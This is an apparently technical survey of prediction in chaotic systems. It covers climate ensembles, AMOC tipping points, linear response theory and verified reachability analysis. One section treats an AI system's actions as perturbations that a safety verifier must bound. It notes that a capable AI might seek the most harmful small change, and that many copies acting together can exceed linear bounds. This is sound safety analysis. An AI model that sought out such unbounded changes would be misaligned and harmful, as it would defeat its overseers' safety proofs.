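These results do not contradict the two-week limit, since they concern the odds for whole weeks. Judah Cohen, one of the researchers, told MIT News that he had never completely believed in that limit. Some of the skill in forecasting temperature may also come from global warming, which makes hot weeks more common than in the previous 20 years. The results show that part of the difficulty of forecasting at these ranges came from model errors that can be corrected.

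### How much chaos can change a regional trend

Averaging over 50 years does not remove all the effects of chaos. Climate researchers measure what remains with an initial-condition large ensemble, in which they run one model many times with the same forcing but different starting states. A difference of 10⁻¹⁴ degrees in starting temperature is enough to make the runs' weather unrelated, typically within a month. The average of the runs estimates the response to forcing, and the runs' departures from that average show how much variation chaos alone can produce.

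Deser and Phillips analysed 100 runs of the climate model CESM2. Between 1972 and 2021, the middle 90% of runs had winter warming trends of 0.13 to 0.60 °C per decade averaged over Europe, or about 0.7 to 3 °C over the 50 years, under the same greenhouse gases. The observed trend was 0.36 °C per decade. Precipitation varied even more, and some runs became wetter in large areas where others became drier.

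For 2022–2071, the forced temperature trend is more than twice the standard deviation of the chaotic trends over 97% of Europe, but the same is true for precipitation over only 2%. Warming is therefore a safe prediction almost everywhere in Europe, while central Europe is about as likely to get wetter winters as drier ones.

A model could exaggerate chaotic trends, so Deser and Phillips compared CESM2 with artificial histories built from observations. Researchers had made these by removing the estimated forced change from about 100 years of data and rearranging the remaining variations in time. The range of trends was broadly similar, though CESM2's trends varied 20 to 40% too much in Scandinavia, Germany and Poland and too little near the Mediterranean.

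Winds can also drift for decades. The summer jet stream over the eastern North Atlantic moved south by about 1.05 degrees of latitude per decade between 1980 and 2019, or more than 450 kilometres in all. Sheng, Methven and colleagues (2026), in *Recent equatorward shift of the summer North Atlantic jet*, found trends from 0.9 degrees south to 1.0 degrees north per decade in 100 runs of another model. They attribute the observed shift mainly to internal variability. That is plausible because the forced trend was weak, but the observed shift is just outside the range of the 100 runs, so the model may be missing something. Sheng and colleagues expect forcing to move the jet beyond its natural range as early as the 2050s.

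Learned climate models would need less computing power to produce such ensembles, but they might underestimate the range of outcomes. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) finds less internal variability in AI models than in a physics-based ensemble for all three quantities it examines, including temperature over land.

### Averages that stay chaotic

In collective chaos, an average over many parts remains chaotic however many parts there are. Suppose every farmer in a country decides how much to plant after seeing last year's total harvest. Farmers plant little after a small harvest, because they have little seed, and little after a large one, because the price is low. Let m be the harvest as a fraction of its maximum, and suppose the next harvest follows Lorenz's simplified rule, 2m when m is below one half and 2 − 2m when it is above, plus each farmer's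 random variation.

If a million farmers each vary by about 0.1, their variations nearly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.0001 in the average. But the rule doubles that error every year, so the forecast fails after about 13 years. Four times as many farmers would halve the initial error, which extends the forecast by only one year. Averaging cancels the farmers' independent variations but not their response to last year's harvest, which they all share.

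An average can keep fluctuating even when its parts don't move together. In 1990 the physicist Kunihiko Kaneko simulated chaotic units that each responded slightly to the average of all the units. The units appeared almost unrelated, but beyond a certain number of units, adding more no longer reduced the fluctuations in their average.

Large totals can be chaotic in nature too. Dalziel and colleagues studied measles counts for whole cities, and the counts for most of the American cities still had positive Lyapunov exponents. Weather involves even larger numbers. Averaging over the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in a cubic metre of air gives a steady temperature and pressure, but those averages follow chaotic laws of their own.

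### Tipping points and the Atlantic circulation

*Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* defines a tipping point as a threshold in external conditions beyond which a small further change can move a system into a different stable state. A simple equation shows why prediction becomes hard near one:

dx/dt = x − x³ − h

Here x is the state and h is the external forcing. When h is 0, the system has stable states at 1 and −1 and an unstable state at 0. It moves to 1 if it starts at 0.001 and to −1 if it starts at −0.001. As h increases, the upper stable state and the unstable state approach each other, until both disappear at h ≈ 0.385. The push needed to move the system from the upper state past the unstable one shrinks from 1 when h is 0 to about 0.11 when h is 0.38. Near the threshold, an ordinary fluctuation may therefore determine which state follows, and when.

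The system also recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the threshold. Its recovery rate is 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 to about 0.19 between those two values of h. Fluctuations become larger and last longer, and researchers look for these changes as early warnings.

Researchers have applied this idea to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, which carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Meltwater and rain make the northern water less salty, so it is less likely to sink. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, published in 2023, used early warning signals to predict a collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* uses a different kind of indicator and also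 concludes that the circulation is heading towards a tipping point.

Other researchers doubt that anyone can date a collapse this way. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 61 experts broadly agreed that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. False alarms are one of their main concerns. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which is too short to separate human influence from natural variation. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* found that, in a climate model with slowly increasing fresh water, the signals became significant only after about 550 years of data, 250 years before the collapse.

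The sceptics have the stronger case about the date. The range of 2037 to 2109 leaves out the largest source of doubt because it assumes that a simple model of tipping is approximately right for the Atlantic. The direction of change is much less controversial, since the workshop broadly agreed that human influence will weaken the circulation.

Tipping points also complicate prediction of the second kind. Lorenz called a system "intransitive" if it has two or more possible sets of long-run statistics and its history determines which one applies. In an "almost intransitive" system, one climate lasts for a long time before giving way to another. He mentioned ice ages as a possible example and said that nobody knew whether the Earth's climate was intransitive. In either case, a long simulation can give consistent averages and still miss another possible climate.

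### Conditions for a predictable total

A large-scale quantity is likely to be predictable when the following conditions hold for the whole forecast period:

| Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| Many weakly correlated parts contribute, and none dominates | One hurricane causes most of a year's insurance losses |
| Errors in the total itself shrink or grow slowly | Measles epidemics in most large American cities |
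| The system stays away from thresholds between stable states | A circulation close to collapse |
| The external conditions are known or predictable | An unexpected volcanic eruption cools the climate |
| The tolerance is wider than the remaining spread | The 50-year trend in central European winter precipitation |

A researcher can partly test the first two conditions by simulating the system with an increasing number of parts, N. If the variance of the average keeps falling in proportion to 1/N, the parts are nearly independent. If the variance levels off, the parts share some influence, and the researcher has to find out whether that influence is predictable. Predicting the effect of a new policy or technology also requires the average to respond smoothly to the change, and in chaotic systems it does not always do so. Even a very narrow ensemble gives only an estimate of what is likely,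 not a guaranteed bound.

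## How long-run averages respond when the system is changed

A small, lasting change to a chaotic system, such as slightly stronger heating of a fluid, soon changes every later detail of its behavior. Its long-run averages may still change only slightly. These averages would be easier to predict if they changed roughly in proportion to the change in the system.

Let ε be the size of the change, μ_ε the invariant measure of the changed system, and A the quantity of interest. The long-run average is ⟨A⟩_ε = ∫ A dμ_ε. The system has linear response if, for small ε,

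⟨A⟩_ε ≈ ⟨A⟩₀ + εR

with an error that shrinks faster than ε. The number R is the derivative of the average, and it exists only if the average changes smoothly.

### Ruelle's formula

In 1997 David Ruelle proved a formula for R in one class of chaotic systems. For a system that moves from x to f(x) at each step, Baladi (2014), in *Linear Response, Or Else*, gives it as

R = Σ ∫ X(x) · ∇(A∘fⁿ)(x) dμ₀(x), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

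X(x) is the extra push, per unit of ε, that the changed system gives to a state arriving at x. A∘fⁿ is the value of A after n steps, and its gradient, ∇(A∘fⁿ), measures how much that value changes if x moves slightly. The product of X and this gradient is therefore the effect of one push on A after n steps. The integral averages this effect over the long-run statistics of the unchanged system, and the sum adds up the effects of all the earlier pushes.

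In a chaotic system the gradient grows exponentially with n, so it seems that the sum should be infinite. An example from Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters (2016), in *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, shows why it need not be. The doubling map multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 2 and keeps the fractional part, which spreads numbers evenly over the range. Suppose we change the rule from 2x to 2x + ε sin(4πx) and measure A = cos(2πx), whose average was 0. The n-th term of Ruelle's formula is then

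−2π × 2ⁿ × ∫ sin(2πx) sin(2π2ⁿx) dx, from 0 to 1

The factor 2ⁿ is the exponential growth. The term equals −π for n = 0, and the integral is exactly zero for every later n because the positive and negative effects cancel. So R = −π, and a change of ε = 0.01 moves the average from 0 to about −0.031.

Something similar happens in other systems with linear response. Chaos stretches any small group of states across the whole attractor, so the effects of an old push on different states increasingly cancel. In directions where nearby states converge, the effects fade without cancelling.

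### Van Kampen's objection

Physicists used linear response long before Ruelle, for example to explain why the current in a wire is proportional to the voltage. In 1971 Nico van Kampen objected that their derivations treated the motion of each particle as a linear response to the force. *On the Fluctuation-Dissipation Relation in non-equilibrium and non-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) restates his objection using Lyapunov exponents. A linear approximation to one trajectory fails after about the horizon time, (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), with the tolerance Δ set to the typical size of the system's fluctuations. According to *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems*, van Kampen estimated that linearity would hold for electrons in a conductor only in fields up to 10⁻¹⁸ volts per centimetre, whereas in real wires it holds at everyday voltages.

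The usual reply, which *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) attributes to Ryogo Kubo, is that van Kampen considered single trajectories, while the theory concerns averages over many. Unstable trajectories mix states, which makes the distribution stable. *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas* supports this reply by proving linear response in a model whose trajectories separate exponentially.

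Kubo's reply explains how linear response can survive chaos, but it does not guarantee linear response in every chaotic system. *Miniatures on Open Quantum Systems* (2026) describes the remaining problem as one of swapping two limits. Over any fixed time, a small enough change to the system has a proportional effect. For long-run averages, time goes to infinity before the change shrinks to zero, and reversing that order can give a different answer.

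### Where linear response holds and where it fails

Ruelle's proof covers only uniformly hyperbolic systems, the same narrow class for which Anosov and Bowen proved shadowing. *Quadratic Response of Random and Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Galatolo and Sedro, 2020) explains that linear response requires no strong assumptions about the deterministic part of a system when independent random noise enters at every step, because the noise smooths the distribution. But randomness does not always guarantee linear response, and the paper cites random rotations that mix slowly and do not respond smoothly to small changes.

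The standard example of failure is the logistic map, a simple model of a population that grows when small and crashes when crowded:

x → ax(1 − x)

When a is near 3.8, some values give chaos and others give a repeating cycle. At a = 3.83, x settles into a cycle of 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Cyclic values of a lie arbitrarily close to every chaotic one, so the long-run average has no ordinary derivative at many chaotic values. The average can also fail to respond smoothly when a moves only among chaotic values.

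The cause is the rounded top of the curve ax(1 − x). States within 0.01 of one half all land within about 0.0004 of the maximum, a/4, so the invariant measure has a spike there whose height at distance s from the maximum is proportional to 1/√s. Each later step carries a copy of the spike elsewhere, without end.

If states separate by an average factor α per step, the n-th spike is lower than the first by a factor of about α^(n/2), but it moves about αⁿε when the parameter changes by ε. The probability that it carries past a fixed point is roughly

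∫ α^(−n/2) s^(−1/2) ds = 2√ε, from 0 to αⁿε

The powers of α cancel, so even very small spikes matter. Dividing by ε gives 2/√ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the derivative does not exist.

Baladi reports a proof that, for certain chaotic values of a, some averages change in proportion to the square root of the change in a. The response of similar maps depends on the shape of their peak. The tent map, which has the same shape as Lorenz's simplified rule, peaks at a sharp corner. Oltiboev (2025), in *Linear response for systems with a cusp*, proves that certain peaks with infinitely steep sides restore linear response. The steep sides spread out states near the maximum, so the density there falls to zero instead of forming a spike or a jump.

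| Peak of the map | Change in an average, up to a constant | For ε = one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded (logistic map) | √ε in the worst known cases | 0.001 |
| Corner with finite slopes (tent map) | ε ln(1/ε) in the worst cases | 0.000014 |
| Sufficiently steep cusp | ε | 0.000001 |

Lorenz's original curve linking successive peaks in Z also has a steep cusp. This may help explain the numerical evidence, cited by Gottwald and colleagues, that his 1963 equations have linear response.

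### Failures that the data do not reveal

Gottwald and colleagues tested how much data it takes to detect the failure of linear response in the logistic map. They chose 20 values of the parameter a near 3.8 at which the map is chaotic, spaced about four millionths apart. For each value, they ran the map for N steps and averaged x. They then tested whether the 20 averages fitted a straight line to within sampling error.

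With 100,000 steps per value, a straight line fitted acceptably (p = 0.15, meaning that chance would produce a misfit at least this large 15% of the time). With a million steps, the same test rejected the line (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). Detecting the failure reliably took about 600,000 steps, and a change one-tenth as large would need about eight times as much data. A quantity designed to track the 11th spike revealed the failure after only 30,000 steps, but choosing it required detailed knowledge of the invariant measure.

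A good straight-line fit is therefore weak evidence that a system has linear response. The fit can still be useful, because an irregularity too small to detect in 100,000 observations may also be too small to matter. But it supports predictions only for the quantity and the range of changes the researchers tested.

Climate scientists have used linear response successfully in many models, and Gottwald and colleagues do not dispute those results. They share the common view that large-scale averages in complex systems usually respond smoothly, except near critical points. But they also cite atmospheric and oceanic models whose statistics do not vary smoothly with their parameters, and conclude that nobody can yet determine whether the whole climate system has linear response.

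### Systems with many parts

A large system might respond smoothly even if its parts do not. Suppose that it consists of many separate logistic maps, with parameters a spread according to a density ν(a). Let Φ(a) be the long-run average for a map with parameter a, which is a very jagged function. If a change adds ε to every parameter, the average over all the maps becomes

∫ Φ(a + ε) ν(a) da = ∫ Φ(a) ν(a − ε) da

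On the right-hand side, ε appears only in ν, so the overall average is smooth if ν is smooth, however jagged Φ is. If the maps have only three parameter values among them, the overall average is a sum of three jagged functions and stays jagged, even with infinitely many maps.

In *On the Validity of Linear Response Theory in High-Dimensional Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, Wormell and Gottwald (2018) used M logistic maps, with parameters spread smoothly between 3.8 and 3.9, to drive one more. The sum of their outputs varied the driven map's parameter, and acted like random noise when divided by √M. The test rejected linear response with 16 driving maps (p ≈ 10⁻⁵) but not with 1,024 (p = 0.27).

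Dividing the sum by M instead made the noise fade as M increased. The test rejected linear response with 16 maps, did not reject it with 1,024 (p ≈ 0.16), and rejected it again with 32,768 (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁰), because too little noise remained to smooth the large map's response. Adding parts to a system can therefore make its response less smooth.

*Linear Response for Macroscopic Observables in High-Dimensional Systems* (Wormell and Gottwald, 2019) extended the analysis to averages over all the parts, whether or not the average feeds back to each part.

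| Parts | No feedback | Feedback, finite number of parts | Feedback, infinitely many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds smoothly | Smooth | Smooth | Depends on how the average itself moves |
| Each fails, parameters vary smoothly | Smooth, at least in practice | Smooth in practice | Depends on how the average itself moves |
| Each fails, few parameter values | Fails | Smooth in practice | Fails |

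In one example of collective chaos, every part responds smoothly by itself, but strong feedback makes the average chaotic. The average is steady when the feedback strength is below about 18.4 and chaotic when it is above about 26.2. In the chaotic range, the long-run value of the average does not vary smoothly with the feedback strength.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and informal arguments, and varying the parameters may smooth the response only in maps like the logistic map. When Wormell and Gottwald tested a two-dimensional map, averaging over smoothly varied parameters removed the large jumps but left the response about as rough as that of a single map.

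### Estimating the response from an unchanged system

The fluctuation-dissipation theorem makes it possible to predict a response without making the change. If the invariant measure has a smooth density ρ, integrating Ruelle's formula by parts gives

R = −Σ ⟨ [∇·(ρX)/ρ](x) × A(fⁿ(x)) ⟩

where the angle brackets denote the long-run average over the unchanged system. The exploding gradient has gone. What remains is the correlation between a function of the present state and the value of A n steps later, which one can estimate from a long record of the system.

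Suppose a temperature anomaly keeps 90% of its value from one day to the next and also receives random noise. Values n days apart then have a correlation of 0.9ⁿ. If a new heat source adds 0.1 °C every day, the average eventually rises by 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 °C. The factor of 10 is the sum of the correlations, so researchers can calculate it from the record of natural fluctuations. Climate researchers often use a version of this calculation that assumes a Gaussian distribution, which is a poor assumption for systems with two preferred states.

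The theorem has a more basic problem in dissipative systems, whose attractors have no volume, so ρ does not exist as an ordinary density. A push usually moves the state partly off the attractor, to states the unchanged system never visits. *Response and Sensitivity Using Markov Chains* (Santos Gutiérrez and Lucarini, 2019) explains that Ruelle's formula includes the response to this off-attractor movement, but natural fluctuations carry no information about it. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) points out that a little noise makes the density smooth and the theorem valid again.

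Researchers can also smooth the density artificially, but the response they then predict can be wrong. When Gottwald and colleagues did this for the logistic map, the predicted response varied with the amount of smoothing and did not match the true response. The same method worked well for a version of the doubling map, which does have linear response.

Santos Gutiérrez and Lucarini use a different method, which divides the possible states into boxes and records the probability of moving from each box to every other. Let M be the matrix of these probabilities, u the long-run share of time in each box, and m the change in M per unit of ε. The response is

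du/dε = (1 − M)⁻¹ m u

where the inverse applies only to changes that keep the total probability at 1. With two boxes the answer is simple. If calm weather turns stormy with probability a each day and stormy weather turns calm with probability b, the long-run share of stormy days is a/(a + b). For a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 the share is 25%, and raising a to 0.11 increases it to 26.8%. The method becomes impractical for detailed models, because 10 boxes for each of 20 variables would make 10²⁰ boxes. Researchers therefore apply it to a few coarse-grained variables.

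### Why gradients explode in long simulations

Engineers often improve a design by calculating the gradient of a simulated result, which is how much the result changes with each parameter. The adjoint method calculates the whole gradient at once by working backwards through the simulation, as 4D-Var does over a 12-hour window. In a long chaotic run, the gradient grows exponentially. *OGF* (2025) demonstrates this for Lorenz's equations, where the growth rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent, 0.91 per unit of time. At that rate, the gradient grows about 80-million-fold in 20 units.

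The gradient is correct for that run, but it gives almost no information about the long-run average. Averaging gradients from many runs works in principle, because they cancel as in Ruelle's formula, but it takes an enormous number of runs. In the doubling-map example, the term for n = 20 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 3 million. Estimating that mean to within 0.1 would take about 10¹⁵ samples.

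The same problem affects the training of neural networks on chaotic data. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) notes that the matrix product that determines the Lyapunov exponent also appears in the training gradient. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) found in tests on Lorenz's equations that a better numerical solver does not help.

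Several methods avoid the explosion:

- Shadowing methods compare the original trajectory with a trajectory of the changed system that stays close to it, instead of one that starts from the same state. The nearby trajectory may be unrepresentative, which can bias the result.
- Methods based on Ruelle's formula, such as the one in *A computable realization of Ruelle's formula for linear response of statistics* (2020), treat the growing and shrinking directions separately. Their cost rises with the number of growing directions.
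- In systems with noise, one can calculate how the change alters the probability of each run, without differentiating the trajectory. *Divergence-kernel method for linear responses of densities and generative models* (2025) develops a related approach.
- OGF adjusts the parameters while the simulation is running and aims directly at the long-run average.

The simplest alternative is to run the model for a long time with and without the change and compare the averages. This needs no gradient, but detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data.

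### Treating an AI system's action as a small change

If someone trying to verify an AI system's safety models its actions as small changes to the world, linear response applies only to the lasting ones, such as a new rule for operating a dam. An action that alters only the present state, such as opening a gate for an hour, could cause a flood but still leave the long-run averages unchanged, provided the world model has only one set of long-run statistics.

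For a lasting change, the verifier may assume a smooth response if the world model meets the conditions of a theorem, which is most likely when the model includes suitable noise. A smooth response may still be large. Systems that rarely switch between states, for example, can be very sensitive to small changes in the switching rates. If both probabilities in the weather example are 100 times smaller, so that a = 0.001 and b = 0.003, stormy days still make up 25% of the total, but raising a by 0.0001 has the same effect as raising it by 0.01 did before.

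A safety proof therefore needs a bound on the size of the response, and noise can provide one without any assumption of linearity. As before, let p be the smallest probability, over all pairs of states, that both move to the same place at the next step. Suppose that the action changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most δ, whatever the present state. Let D be the largest change in the long-run probability of any event. One step reduces an existing difference to at most (1 − p)D and adds at most δ, so D ≤ (1 − p)D + δ, which gives

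D ≤ δ/p

In the first weather example, p is 0.4 and δ is 0.01, so the bound is 2.5 percentage points, and the actual change was 1.8. In a detailed model of the world, p may be so small that the bound is useless. Treating a month as one step increases p, but it also gives the action more time to have an effect, which increases δ.

The bound has to cover the most harmful change the AI system could make, because a capable system might find it. Galatolo and Sedro describe the problem of choosing, from a set of small changes, the one that shifts a system's statistics most in a desired direction. The size of the shift also depends on the timing of the change. *Local Detailed Balance in the Lorenz Model* (2026) finds that at the threshold where steady circulation becomes unstable, a constant small push has a limited effect, but the linear response to a push repeated at the system's natural frequency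 grows without limit. If a million copies of an AI system each make the same small change, the verifier has to treat them as one combined change, which may be too large for a linear approximation.

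## Computing every state a chaotic system could reach

Reachability analysis tries to rule out even a single disaster in the near term, which a prediction of how an action changes long-run averages cannot do. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, starting from a given set of initial states. If this set contains no unsafe state at any time up to T, the system is safe until T from any of those initial states.

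Computers can rarely calculate a reachable set exactly, so they calculate an enclosure, a simpler shape that contains it. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach them. A useful enclosure therefore has to stay small, which is hard in a chaotic system.

### Arithmetic with intervals

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. Interval arithmetic calculates with these limits instead of single numbers:

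[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd; largest of ac, ad, bc, bd]

The computer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding cannot push the true answer outside the interval. But the method treats every appearance of a variable as independent. If x is in [0, 1], the method evaluates x − x as [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

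*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) gives a simple way to advance a box X through a time step h when the system follows dx/dt = f(x). The computer searches for a larger box B that contains X + [0, h] × f(B). No trajectory from X can then leave B during the step, so X + h × f(B) contains every possible state at the end of the step.

For example, let dx/dt = −x, with x starting in [1, 2] and h = 0.1. The box B = [0.8, 2] passes the test, and the new enclosure is [0.8, 1.92]. The true reachable set is about [0.90, 1.81], so it has narrowed while the enclosure has widened. An enclosure can never shrink with this method, because adding two intervals adds their widths.

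### The wrapping effect

Boxes also grow when a system rotates. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) illustrates this with an idealised pendulum. On a graph of the pendulum's angle and speed in suitable units, its state moves around a circle at a constant rate. A square of possible states rotates at the same rate and keeps its size.

Suppose that at each step the computer turns the square by 45 degrees and then encloses it in a new upright square, which is √2 times as wide. Each step starts from the previous enclosure, and the resulting growth, called the wrapping effect, makes the enclosure (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide after a full turn of eight steps.

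Smaller steps make it worse. Turning a square by a small angle θ and enclosing it again multiplies its width by cos θ + sin θ, or about 1 + θ. With n steps in a full turn, θ is 2π/n, and the total growth is about

(1 + 2π/n)ⁿ

As n increases, this approaches e^(2π), or about 535. After a second turn, the enclosure would be about 287,000 times too wide, even though the true set stays the same size.

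### Lohner's moving coordinates

Rudolf Lohner's method lets the box turn with the system. It stores a centre c, a box of values y and a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the enclosure is the set of all points c + Qy. If a step multiplies small differences by a matrix A, the computer

1. calculates AQ,
2. splits it into Q′R, where Q′ again has perpendicular columns and R has only zeros below its diagonal,
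3. replaces the box of y values with R times that box, and
4. moves the centre and widens the box to cover rounding errors and any curvature in the motion.

For the pendulum, A is a pure rotation, so R leaves the box unchanged and the wrapping disappears. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives a more general bound for systems that apply the same matrix A at every step. Apart from a constant factor and the errors added along the way, the width grows no faster than ρⁿ over n steps, where ρ is the size of A's largest eigenvalue. The true set grows at this rate in the long run.

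*An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) describes a refinement that many programs use. It keeps the initial uncertainty in one slanted box and collects the small errors from each step in a second box with perpendicular sides. According to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025), experts regard Lohner's technique as the best remedy for wrapping, but nobody has studied its computational complexity. The technique works poorly when the motion bends the set, because a box has flat sides however it is turned.

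### Zonotopes

A zonotope has more sides than a box. It consists of all points

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_m g_m

where c is the centre, each g is a line segment's direction and length, and each a can be any number from −1 to 1. In a plane, two segments make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. To apply a matrix A, the computer multiplies the centre and every segment by A. The result is exact apart from rounding, so a linear step causes no wrapping.

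Each step also introduces new errors, which add about one segment per variable. After 1,000 steps, the zonotope for a system with 15 variables would have about 15,000 extra segments. Programs therefore replace the shortest segments with a box from time to time, which brings back a little wrapping. Zonotopes also have no hollows, so if the true set bends into a C shape, the zonotope has to include the space inside the C.

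### Taylor models

Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz developed enclosures that can bend. As *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) explains, a Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(z) − p(z) is in I for every z in the starting box. In reachability analysis, f gives the later state as a function of the starting state z. The computer inserts a trial Taylor model into the right-hand side of

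x(t) = z + ∫ f(x(s)) ds, from 0 to t

where f is now the system's rate of change. If the result fits inside the trial model, the trial model contains the true solution. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) reports that this almost eliminates wrapping and can carry large starting regions over long times.

To save memory, programs move small terms of the polynomial into the interval I. In a chaotic system, this eventually fails. Each step of the logistic map squares x, which doubles the degree of the polynomial that links x to its starting value. After 20 steps the degree is about a million. A program that keeps only the first few powers must put all the higher powers into I, which soon becomes as wide as the attractor.

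### Splitting the set

Any of these shapes works better on a smaller set. When a box becomes too wide, Tucker's program cuts it in half and follows each half separately. The pieces crowd together in directions where the system contracts, so their union can become thinner even if no single box does. In *Verified Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems*, Immler describes splitting and recombining sets as necessary for chaotic systems.

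Splitting takes a lot of computation in systems with many variables, because halving a box in each of n directions makes 2ⁿ pieces. The table shows how many numbers each method stores.

| Method | 3 variables | 15 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 6 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Lohner's coordinates | 15 | 255 | 1 million |
| Zonotope with 100 segments per variable | 903 | 22,515 | 100 million |
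| Taylor model with powers up to 3 | 66 | 12,270 | 170 billion |
| Boxes, after halving every side once | 48 | 983,040 | 2 × 10³⁰⁴ |

For a weather model, Lohner's matrix would be as impractically large as the Kalman filter's table of error covariances.

### Overestimation and true stretching

An enclosure can grow because the reachable set is growing or because the method overestimates that set. Better methods reduce only the overestimate. For example, if a system rotates by one radian per unit of time while small differences grow at a rate of 0.1, the true set's width grows as e^(0.1t). With very short steps, the width of an upright box grows as e^(1.1t), because wrapping the rotated set in a new box at each step adds 1 to the rate. If the enclosure can become 1,000 times wider before it touches an unsafe state, safety can be proved for 6.3 units of time with boxes and 69 with a perfect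 method.

No method can prove the system safe beyond 69 time units, because by then it can reach the unsafe state. The horizon formula gives this limit, with the width of the initial set as the starting error. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, a set one millionth of a unit wide grows to about one unit wide in 15 time units. Splitting the set keeps each piece small, but the pieces spread out along the attractor, and their union is as wide as the unsplit set would be.

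One can estimate how much an enclosure overestimates the true set of reachable states by running ordinary simulations from many points in the initial set. The true set is at least as wide as the spread of the simulated results. If the enclosure is only slightly wider than that spread, a better method will not narrow it much.

Stretching matters less if the starting state is known exactly, because Clean Numerical Simulation can follow a single trajectory for a long time. *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014) reports that two different numerical methods agreed on such a trajectory. This agreement is strong evidence that the trajectory is accurate, but it is not a guaranteed enclosure. Nobody can measure a physical system to hundreds of digits, so the method does not extend safety proofs for real systems.

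### Proofs about chaotic systems

Mathematicians have nevertheless used enclosures to prove that systems are chaotic. For decades, nobody had proved that the Lorenz equations have the chaotic attractor seen in simulations, and in 1998 Stephen Smale included the question in a list of problems for the next century. Tucker proved that they do by following small sets of states for one circuit at a time, so the sets had little time to stretch.

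Tucker started with one tiny square on the plane Z = 27 and computed a region guaranteed to contain all the trajectories from it until they returned to the plane. He added more squares wherever they landed and repeated the process until no new squares were needed. This took 7,260 squares for one half of the Lorenz attractor, and symmetry covered the other half. Apart from trajectories that run into the resting state at the origin, every trajectory that starts in these squares keeps returning to them.

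The program also computed bounds on the directions in which nearby states separate and on the amount of stretching. In some places, states moved closer together over a circuit even in those directions. But apart from an initial segment, Tucker could divide every trajectory into blocks of at most 31 circuits, with differences growing by a factor of more than 2.79 over each block. He proved that the attractor exists, that it survives small changes to the equations, and that almost all nearby starting states lead to the same long-run averages.

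Near the origin the motion becomes so slow that a step-by-step calculation might never finish. Tucker stopped the calculation at a small cube around the origin and used formulas to bound where trajectories leave the cube. The whole computation took about 100 hours on 20 machines.

Tucker later found and fixed some bugs in his program, so an independent check was worthwhile. For *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (2018), Immler wrote a new program using zonotopes and proved it correct with Isabelle, software that checks mathematical proofs. The new program confirmed Tucker's numerical results in 131 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for Tucker's program on a modern computer. Immler had to assume the formulas used near the origin rather than verify them. His earlier program needed about 7,000 hours to enclose the attractor, while the new one can do it in about 3,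 mainly because it splits sets less often. *Computer assisted proof of the existence of the Lorenz attractor* (2017) proves that a related set of equations, the Shimizu–Morioka system, has the same kind of attractor.

Enclosures can also handle some systems with infinitely many variables. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts, describes a curve that is a sum of infinitely many sine waves. In *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line*, Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2017) stored the sizes of the first 15 waves and used a single formula to bound the rest. This works because the equation damps short waves strongly. At the setting they studied, the linear part of the equation makes only the first two waves grow and shrinks the 16th at a rate of about 7,700 per unit of time.

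They proved that the equation has two repeating solutions and that other solutions move between their neighbourhoods in any chosen order, including one set by coin tosses. Stretching helped because they had to show that each small set stretches across the next one. Following the sets for several crossings increased the stretching, so the proof could tolerate more overestimation. But the theorem does not show that a typical starting state leads to chaotic motion, and it covers only one setting of the equation.

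### The 2026 verification competition

Engineers mostly apply reachability analysis to systems that settle down or repeat. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) compare six programs on seven test problems, none of which they describe as chaotic. The table leaves out one of the six, KeYmaera X, which proves results symbolically and mostly handled simplified versions of the problems.

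| Problem | Variables | Time span | Run times in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2 | 3.64 units | JuliaReach 1.6, CORA 9.6, DynIbex 21, Ariadne 81 |
| Chemical reaction, hardest version | 3 | 40 seconds | JuliaReach 217, CORA 310, Ariadne 594, DynIbex 6,432 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 200 minutes | CORA 37, JuliaReach 61, DynIbex 141 |
| Two linked oscillators | 5 | 7 units | JuliaReach 0.4, PRoTECT 338, CORA 571, DynIbex 1,028 |
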